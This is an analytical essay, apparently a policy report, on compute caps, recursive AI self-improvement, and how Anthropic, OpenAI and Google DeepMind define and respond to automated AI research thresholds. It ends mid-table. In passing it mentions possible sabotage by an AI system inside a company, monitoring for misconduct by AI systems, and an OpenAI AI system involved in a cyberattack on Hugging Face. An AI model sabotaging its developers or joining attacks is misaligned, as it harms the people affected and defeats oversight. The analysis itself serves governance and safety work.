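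Running more AI researchers may not help much, however. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, with each 1% increase in speed costing about $2,500 in labour. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about newer models or wider research.

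Training time is another obstacle. If a run takes three months, a new generation can't arrive every three weeks. Forethought argues that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. After a ninefold gain, for example, a developer could train a model with three times the effective compute in a third of the time. Davidson and Houlden simulate this trade-off and still find that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year.

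### Progress that depends on scale

Every estimate of r comes from a period when training runs were growing quickly. If many of the gains needed that growth, r would be lower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The two changes that favour larger runs, the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The other changes together multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6.

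If later progress had the same mix and a cap removed the part that depends on scale, the language-model estimate of 1.89 would fall to about 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency would then take more than 10 times as long as the one before, so the loop would stall almost immediately. Davidson and Houlden's allowance for fixed hardware cuts r by much less, a little under half. But even a small cut could matter. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the return by about 6% is enough to prevent an explosion.

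A cap could also slow discovery. A method that works well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers might overlook it. Small improvements also add up to less than expected. In the same paper, combining the tested changes raised efficiency 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. An AI that found many minor improvements might therefore achieve much less than their separate gains would suggest.

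Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed run, as academic laboratories with little compute already do to some extent. The reconstruction also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and didn't test changes to training data. It therefore shows that a cap could slow the loop a great deal, but it can't rule out that human or AI researchers would find a way around the cap.

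Dependence on scale also makes the next gate more dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability is stuck at T². If automated researchers have pushed A far beyond that point, their work has no visible effect under the cap. Raising the cap fourfold then raises C 16-fold. Reviewers could see months of slow progress, approve a normal step and get the equivalent of two.

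### What the evidence from 2026 changes

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the loop was already sustaining itself. They measured capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. They calculated that the loop accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true increase per point was probably even lower.

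But 9% is an average over a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure is probably rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Two months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages and asks what the finding says about each:

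- **From capability to research labour.** This link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. A moderate rise in capability produced a large increase in useful labour.
- **From research labour to total research effort.** Davidson makes only a minor update here. A doubling of speed without faster compute growth rules out the view that chips stop extra labour from mattering at all. They could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more likely.
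- **From research effort to capability.** This link looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made gains easier to find.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than expected, but that an explosion afterwards is far from inevitable. This seems right, particularly when compute is capped. Anthropic's compute was still growing while METR measured the speed-up, so the company wasn't under the constraint that a cap would impose. METR reported seeing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether that analysis would apply to a company with fixed training runs.

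Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same report. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, but thinks a reasonable default assumption is that researchers will speed up more and more as AI improves.

The extrapolation depends on AI labour growing faster than ideas become harder to find. Cotra points out that uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose efficiency is growing 36-fold a year, which is the working baseline at double speed. Under the feedback equation, keeping that up requires total research effort to grow 20-fold a year if r is 1.2, and 88-fold if r is 0.8. AI labour grows with efficiency, so it also grows 36-fold, which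 is more than enough if r is 1.2 but far too little if r is 0.8.

Cotra also assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so enough extra labour can always make research faster. If the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research. A cap would also remove the growth in training compute that contributed to Anthropic's progress. A one-year forecast for an uncapped company is therefore too fast for a capped one, though nobody knows by how much.

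### Which outcomes justify a hard ceiling

A temporary speed-up is the easiest outcome for a gate to handle. AI might make the easy improvements first and then progress more slowly. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that part achieves almost nothing. An ordinary gate already lets reviewers keep the cap where it is until the burst has passed and they have tested the improved models.

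But a temporary speed-up can still be very large. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that fully automated research would initially make software progress 8 times as fast as a baseline in which efficiency doubles every three months. Even with r at 0.8, efficiency would then rise by a factor of about 4,000 in 14 months, equivalent to six compute steps, and only later steps would each take longer than a six-month review. Even a slowing feedback loop could therefore carry a model far past anything the reviewers had tested, and a hard ceiling would be justified if they had reason to expect a burst of that size.

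If research settles at a steady faster rate, the gates work only if that rate is below the break-even point. Davidson expects automation to make overall progress 2 to 3 times as fast without any compounding, but the working baseline of 6 allows algorithmic research to speed up by a factor of only about 1.5. On those numbers, a hard ceiling is justified even if Good was wrong about an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't slow the research already under way, but it would stop regulators from adding more compute to a process they can no longer assess.

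The case for stopping is strongest if progress compounds, and the ceiling then has to apply before the acceleration is obvious. If r is 1.2, the fourth compute step's worth of progress takes less than two months, so even a review shortened to three months would be too slow. Waiting to see whether progress is compounding doesn't help much. In the first table's example, the second doubling of efficiency takes 2.4 months if r is 0.8 and 1.8 months if r is 1.2, a gap that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. The difference is clear by the fourth doubling, which takes 3.4 months or 1.4 months, but efficiency has already risen 16-fold by then.

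## How developers define the threshold

If a hard ceiling on compute has to apply before it's obvious that AI progress is speeding up, reviewers need a definition of automated AI research that they can use early. The main existing definitions come from AI companies' safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Several include automated AI research. These lists weren't designed for a system of compute limits, but a regulator drafting a hard ceiling would probably start from one of them.

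The definitions vary widely. OpenAI wrote both the mildest, which amounts to roughly one extra engineer for every researcher, and the most demanding, which requires progress at five times its old speed for several months. The definitions also differ in how early they can give a warning. A leading indicator, such as a test of research skill, can show the danger before progress speeds up, while a lagging indicator, such as a bend in the trend of benchmark scores, shows it only afterwards.

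### Anthropic's first two thresholds

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls these levels AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

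A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to the policy's change log, the main worry at this level was possible sabotage by an AI system inside the company, rather than speed.

AI R&D-5 was about speed. A model reached it by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, which Anthropic defined as two years of normal progress in one. The company took the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 as normal and estimated it from three yearly factors:

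4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (improvements after pre-training) ≈ 35

Two years of growth at that pace would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it were 2, the yearly figure would be about 24 and the threshold about 550.

The test applied to the world's most capable model, whether or not it was Anthropic's, and counted growth from any cause. If algorithms and post-training had improved at their usual pace, a company could have reached 1,000-fold growth by using about 120 times as much training compute as the year before. A compute regulator would have little need for a research threshold to detect that increase in compute.

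The 2025 policy also required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Fourfold growth takes 4.7 months at a rate of 35-fold a year, and 2.4 months at the AI R&D-5 pace. Anthropic had already dropped a three-month schedule because it pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. A developer at this threshold would therefore have needed assessments more often than Anthropic thought it could do them properly.

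Anthropic reasoned that it could rule out both levels if a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, because such a model couldn't automate a researcher either. This test works only while models fail those tasks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that the level was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

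### How the wording changed in 2026

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped AI R&D-4. It moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold and kept one threshold for research ability, which a model meets if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Formally, this threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. The company said it might make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Version 3.4, from July, repeats this statement but does not add any such thresholds.

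Readers soon pointed out that the new threshold could refer to a model that doubles either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

The two readings set very different thresholds. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling research labour makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the speed of overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. Under the stricter reading of the February text, a company would have had to act much sooner.

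Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) put the April clarification into effect. Under this version, the threshold is met if models could replace the company's whole research staff, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is probably the cause.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the doubling test harder to meet. The April version required progress to be double the pace Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing much to research. The July version also requires it to be double the fastest pace the company has actually seen, over at least three generations of models, without much contribution from AI.

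Suppose effective compute used to grow 9-fold a year, but good ideas are running out and growth would now drop to 3-fold a year without AI. AI tools restore it to 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because a 9-fold increase equals two successive 3-fold increases. This meets that part of the April test but not the July version, because progress is no faster than it was before.

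Anthropic made the change with cases like this in mind. The company reasons that the trend may continue if other factors keep slowing research down as fast as AI speeds it up. Anthropic intends the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July version also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could." This stricter standard makes sense for a company trying to identify a feedback loop, but a compute gate that uses it could miss a steady speed-up, which can be enough for progress to get ahead of the reviews.

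### The two current tests

Anthropic's models would meet the substitution test if they could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. For example, if the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all the same work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the test.

The test is about ability, so the company can meet it without dismissing anyone. A test that required full automation in practice might never be met, because Anthropic does not plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports this statement from Anthropic's share prospectus.

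Substitution is in principle a leading indicator, but it may come late because the test requires models to "fully" replace people. Models that did 95% of the research work would fail if people still had to do the rest, even if research were moving much faster. Doubling the rate of progress takes roughly five times as much research labour, and models could provide that without replacing everyone.

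The doubling test is likely to be met first. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, with 3-fold growth from compute and 3-fold from algorithms. At double speed, it grows 81-fold in a year. Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal factor, would be only about 1.3 times the normal speed (ln 18 / ln 9).

The 81-fold figure and the 1,000-fold figure in the 2025 policy both mean double speed, but they start from different normal years. The first assumes 9-fold growth in a normal year, which is only an example, while the second uses an estimate of 35-fold growth. If effective compute does grow 35-fold in a normal year, a year of 81-fold growth is just 24% faster than usual. A regulator who copied the 81-fold figure into a rule without its baseline could therefore stop escalation over a fairly ordinary year.

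### Which years count as normal

Anthropic used to use a fixed date as the baseline. The baseline now depends on when AI began to contribute significantly to research, and people can disagree about when that was.

The dispute matters because Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress became nearly twice as fast after April 2024. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. If so, the faster pace may count as the rate of progress without AI, and doubling that rate would mean going almost four times as fast as before April 2024.

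Under the 2025 policy, the same speed-up alone would have nearly triggered AI R&D-5, whatever its cause. This comparison is rough because Ho and colleagues measured benchmark performance, while AI R&D-5 used effective compute. The newer definition avoids that false alarm, but its threshold rises whenever people find a faster way to make progress. Anthropic also doesn't specify what counts as a model generation, which leaves some freedom in choosing the fastest stretch.

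The phrase "observe or expect" lets the company act on a forecast, so a measurement that would otherwise lag can give a warning. Anthropic has used this wording. Zinner reports that in November 2026 the company announced it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Cotra, however, thinks the progress already observed was enough to meet it. Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the material Anthropic had kept METR from publishing.

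### What a compute cap does to the doubling test

A cap on training runs would make Anthropic's current wording of the threshold much less sensitive to automated AI research, because the fastest past progress happened while training compute was growing, and a cap would stop that growth.

In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year without a cap. Under a cap, only algorithms contribute, so it grows 3-fold. If AI then doubles the speed of algorithmic research, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year. That is twice the pace expected under the cap without AI, but only equal to the normal pace without a cap. Doubling that uncapped pace would require 81-fold growth from algorithms alone, or algorithmic progress at four times its normal speed.

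The illustrative regime breaks down much earlier, when efficiency grows 16-fold a year, or 2.5 times as fast as in this example. Between 2.5 and 4 times normal speed, the developer is moving faster than the reviewers can keep up with, but the threshold has not yet triggered. The gap is wider under the working baseline of 6-fold efficiency growth, with compute still growing 3-fold before the cap. In that case, the gate fails at about 1.5 times normal speed and the threshold triggers at about 3.2 times.

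The April wording would work better under a cap, because it compares progress with the pace expected without AI, which already accounts for compute that has stopped growing. It triggers when algorithmic research doubles in speed, which is before the break-even point of 2.5 in the policy's example. At the working baseline, where the break-even point is 1.5, that is still too late. A regulator would do better to measure algorithmic progress directly and set the trigger at the fastest pace a review can keep up with, which may not be a doubling.

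### Who applies Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. Anthropic changed the wording of the research threshold three times between February and July 2026, and by November it was considering revising the policy again, according to IT之家.

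Since April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission one only if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold and has removed important information from the public version of the report. Anthropic may therefore have answered the hardest question, whether a model crosses the threshold, before an outsider is asked. Anthropic can go beyond this requirement voluntarily, as METR's review of the August report shows.

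Anthropic gives sensible reasons for each change and publishes a change log that lets others judge them, so the rewording was not necessarily self-serving. But under staged compute limits, a company couldn't be allowed to edit the definition that its permission to scale depends on.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from moving as staff get used to better tools.

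OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can improve itself recursively, meaning that it can fully automate AI research. A model qualifies by meeting either a leading or a lagging test. The leading test is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging test is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

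A May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong argued that these definitions leave key terms undefined, trigger too late and lack outside evaluation. All three objections have some merit, but they don't apply equally to both levels.

OpenAI's wording leaves unclear how much the assistant in its High level would speed up research. If the assistant is worth as much as the researcher it helps, research labour doubles and overall progress goes about 1.3 times as fast by Redwood Research's formula. If it is worth a quarter as much, progress goes about 1.1 times as fast. But an AI assistant can also work around the clock, which is three engineers' worth of hours, so labour would quadruple and progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. "Superhuman" is also ambiguous, since a system could be better than the average research scientist but worse than the best, or better at running experiments but worse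 at choosing them.

The four-week limit in the lagging test is imprecise because the time between o1 and o3 can be measured in several ways. Four weeks is a fifth of 20, so OpenAI is treating the step from o1 to o3 as about 20 weeks of work. That fits the 19 weeks between the full releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later. The full release of o3 came 31 weeks after the preview. Depending on which dates count, a fifth of the time ranges from under three weeks to just over six.

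A bigger problem is that the lagging test is met late. If "several months" means three, a developer moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before meeting the test, or about three steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. If it means six, the developer would make two and a half years' worth. A company that stayed at four times the 2024 pace would never meet the test.

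A three-month confirmation period would be too long for the illustrative compute regime. If efficiency grows sixfold in a normal year, research at five times normal speed would add the equivalent of a fourfold compute step about every eight weeks. The developer would gain about one and a half steps by the end of the period.

OpenAI's High level is much better timed than its other level. An assistant who doubles research labour speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of about 1.46, just short of the break-even at the working baseline. The match is a coincidence and depends on rough exponents. A regulator would still prefer High as the ceiling, provided someone defined what counts as an assistant.

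OpenAI applies the definitions itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below High when it released the model in August 2025. The automated "research intern" that the company announced in September 2026 sounds much like the assistant in the definition, but whether it qualifies may depend on whether it performs at the level of a mid-career engineer or only an intern.

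### Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats speeding up research separately from replacing researchers. Version 3.1 (April 2026) has a level for each, acceleration and automation. The wording discussed here is from version 3.0 (September 2025).

Under the September version of Google's definition, a model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates as a result. The February 2025 version also covered models that could be used this way, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Because the September version applies only after the speed-up has happened, a model may reach the level later than it would have under the February version. The September version also gives no number, so Google decides what "substantially" means and which historical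 period to use for comparison.

Google's automation level is closer to Anthropic's substitution test. It describes a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers working on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one. If one is enough, a model would reach Google's threshold much earlier than Anthropic's, because a small team with a narrow job is easier to replace than an entire research staff. Google's definition is stricter about cost, because a model four times as expensive as the people it replaced would pass Anthropic's test but probably not Google's.

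Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a capability level, and leaves the response to internal councils. These tests can work for a threshold based on automation, since testers can give a model research tasks. It is harder to give early warning of a threshold that requires research to have already accelerated.

Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets a threshold at AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. AI would reach this threshold late, since it would have to automate the whole process from the first idea to release. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, treats AI research as one example of expert-level work that a model might do autonomously, so its threshold is more about autonomy in general than about faster AI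 progress.

### One model, different verdicts

A hypothetical model can do everything an entry-level researcher does. It writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, but it is poor at deciding what to investigate, so people still do that. With its help, each researcher supplies three times as much labour as in 2024. By Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic research would then go 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.55 times as fast.

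This model crosses Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 threshold but meets neither of its current tests, since people still choose the research and the pace of progress hasn't doubled. On most readings it crosses OpenAI's High level, because tripling a researcher's labour is like adding two colleagues, but it is far from OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind could argue either way about whether the model reaches its acceleration level. Whether it reaches the automation level depends on whether one fully automated team is enough.

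Under a compute cap, the model would already be too fast for its reviewers. If efficiency normally rises sixfold a year, the working baseline, then algorithmic research at 1.8 times normal speed raises it about 27-fold, well above the break-even of 16. A regulator using OpenAI's High level would stop raising the cap, while one using Anthropic's current definition would keep raising it.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far apart the thresholds are. High requires about 2 times the 2024 amount of research labour if the assistant is as productive as the researcher, Anthropic's doubling requires about 5 times, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up requires about 34 times. The last figure is very uncertain, ranging from 16 to more than 600 with the other exponents that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible.

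| Definition | What it measures | Baseline | Leads or lags | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025, withdrawn) | Ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work | None | Leads | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025, withdrawn) | About 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | Average of early 2018 to early 2024 | Lags, unless projected | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
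| Anthropic, substitution (July 2026) | Ability to replace all research staff, within a factor of 5 in cost | Current staff | Leads in principle, but probably after progress has doubled | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, doubling (July 2026) | Twice the rate of overall progress, plausibly due to automation | Both the expected pace and the fastest past pace without much help from AI | Lags if observed, leads if expected | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
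| OpenAI, High | Effect equal to a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Mostly leads | Leadership, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, Critical (agent) | A superhuman research scientist | None | Leads | Leadership, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 | Lags | Leadership, advised by an internal group |
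| Google DeepMind, acceleration (version 3.0) | Substantially faster AI progress through use of the model | "Historical rates" | Lags | Internal councils |
| Google DeepMind, automation (version 3.0) | Ability to do all the work of any AI research team at similar cost | Current teams | Leads | Internal councils |

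## What crossing the threshold obliges anyone to do

In November 2026, Zinner reported, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Its policy did not require it to stop training. Anthropic had promised to do more about security, monitoring and outside review at the threshold, and to delay development only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical level, but can resume once it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Google DeepMind responds with tighter security and a written safety argument. A hard ceiling would require more than any of these policies.

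### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

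The promise always had an exception, which was narrow at first. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

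Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0 because of a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

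How far a developer falls behind by pausing depends on how fast its rivals are moving. At the working baseline of sixfold efficiency growth a year, a rival becomes about 1.6 times as efficient during a three-month pause. If AI has doubled the speed of the rival's research, it becomes about 2.4 times as efficient. A developer would therefore fall furthest behind by pausing at the point when a threshold for automated research would call for it.

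Anthropic's other reason is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause or very costly safeguards, the company has an incentive not to declare it. This is a real problem for the automated research threshold, which depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic declared the crossing in November, when doing so no longer obliged it to pause, but that doesn't prove it would have kept quiet under the old policy.

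Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to solve the problem. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending a release would not, in their view, have the same effect. They add that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them too. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it has.

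They still came to view the new policy more favourably than at first, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and using the exception.

When compute limits are raised in stages, Anthropic's argument is mainly a reason to make the stop condition binding on everyone. It explains why one company might not stop alone, but it doesn't apply if all its rivals have to stop too.

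### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Anthropic lists five things it will do once it reaches the threshold:

- It will carry out "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, misconduct by people or AI systems, and suspicious training data. It calls this goal "eyes on everything".
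- It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings.
- It will improve its internal testing until its own staff are better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes together.
- It will publish the results in its risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

Several of these measures are goals in a separate safety roadmap, which Anthropic can revise and doesn't treat as hard commitments. They also fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the industry. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe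 on their own.

The outside review doesn't delay development either. Management approves a risk report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. At the working baseline and double speed, efficiency rises by about a third in 30 days. The reviewers can publish criticism, including of the company's redactions, but they can't block a decision.

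Anthropic's procedure is stricter if it defends going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals already impose similar risks. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

The only promises to delay are in Appendix A of the July policy, which sets out three scenarios. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | When the delay ends |
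|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | When it can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs | When it has caught up |
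| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | No delay promised |

These scenarios leave out the most worrying case, in which at least one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no obligation to delay in that case, although it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The first scenario may also be rare, because Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close while a rival was openly pursuing the same capability. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the company's first goal.

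In the first scenario, Anthropic can end its delay because a competitor has caught up, even if its own model is no safer. An international stop would have to continue in that case, because a second developer with the same ability makes the situation more dangerous.

### OpenAI's halt

Of the three developers' policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to requiring a stop. When a model becomes capable of fully automated AI research, which the framework rates as Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It says new capabilities and risks could otherwise emerge faster than its oversight could identify and address them.

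The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the halt depends on a standard OpenAI hasn't written yet. Read literally, the framework lets the halt end once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, though elsewhere it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the safeguards are good enough.

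At the lower High level, the only specific response OpenAI lists for self-improvement is stronger security. For cyber capabilities at the same level, it also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model. The difference is odd because a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

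### A Critical finding in practice

OpenAI first faced a possible Critical finding in August 2026. It concerned cyberattacks, but the framework prescribes the same halt for self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

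OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that failed to meet stricter security requirements and let the others continue. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the result as slower development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller ones to check the model's behaviour. Many other Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

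OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. If automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Besides the finding about Astra, the reasons OpenAI cited for the pause included an earlier incident in which one of its AI systems was involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing.

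On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It released the model two days later (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*), less than four weeks after the first warning.

This episode is good evidence that a company will make real sacrifices because of its own framework. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is how a warning threshold should work. But it treated the finding as a list of repairs to make before moving on, so the threshold worked as a gate. That may be a good approach for cyber capabilities, where isolating a model and restricting its users directly reduce the danger.

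The same approach would be less convincing for automated research, because better isolation wouldn't slow the research down. A short pause in training would also do little if OpenAI's researchers could still use existing models to look for better algorithms. An automated AI researcher is one of the company's main goals, so achieving it could trigger a halt that OpenAI would be keen to end.

### Google DeepMind's response

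Google DeepMind promises safeguards rather than a halt. In its September 2025 framework, the company recommends security at level 3 of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for models that reach its acceleration level, and level 4 for those that reach its automation level. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and many insiders, and level 4 should withstand most operations by the leading state hackers. The recommendations are meant for the whole industry, and the company says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

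Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that the risks have been made manageable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its capability levels. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also applies some protections before a model reaches a capability level.

Google's rule covers internal use, which is a strength because a research model would have most of its effect inside the company. If Google followed the rule strictly, a model without an approved safety case could not do research across the company. But Google's own councils approve the safety case, research can go ahead at full speed once they do, and smaller internal projects may fall outside the rule.

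| Developer and level | Stop or delay | Security and other safeguards | Reporting and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
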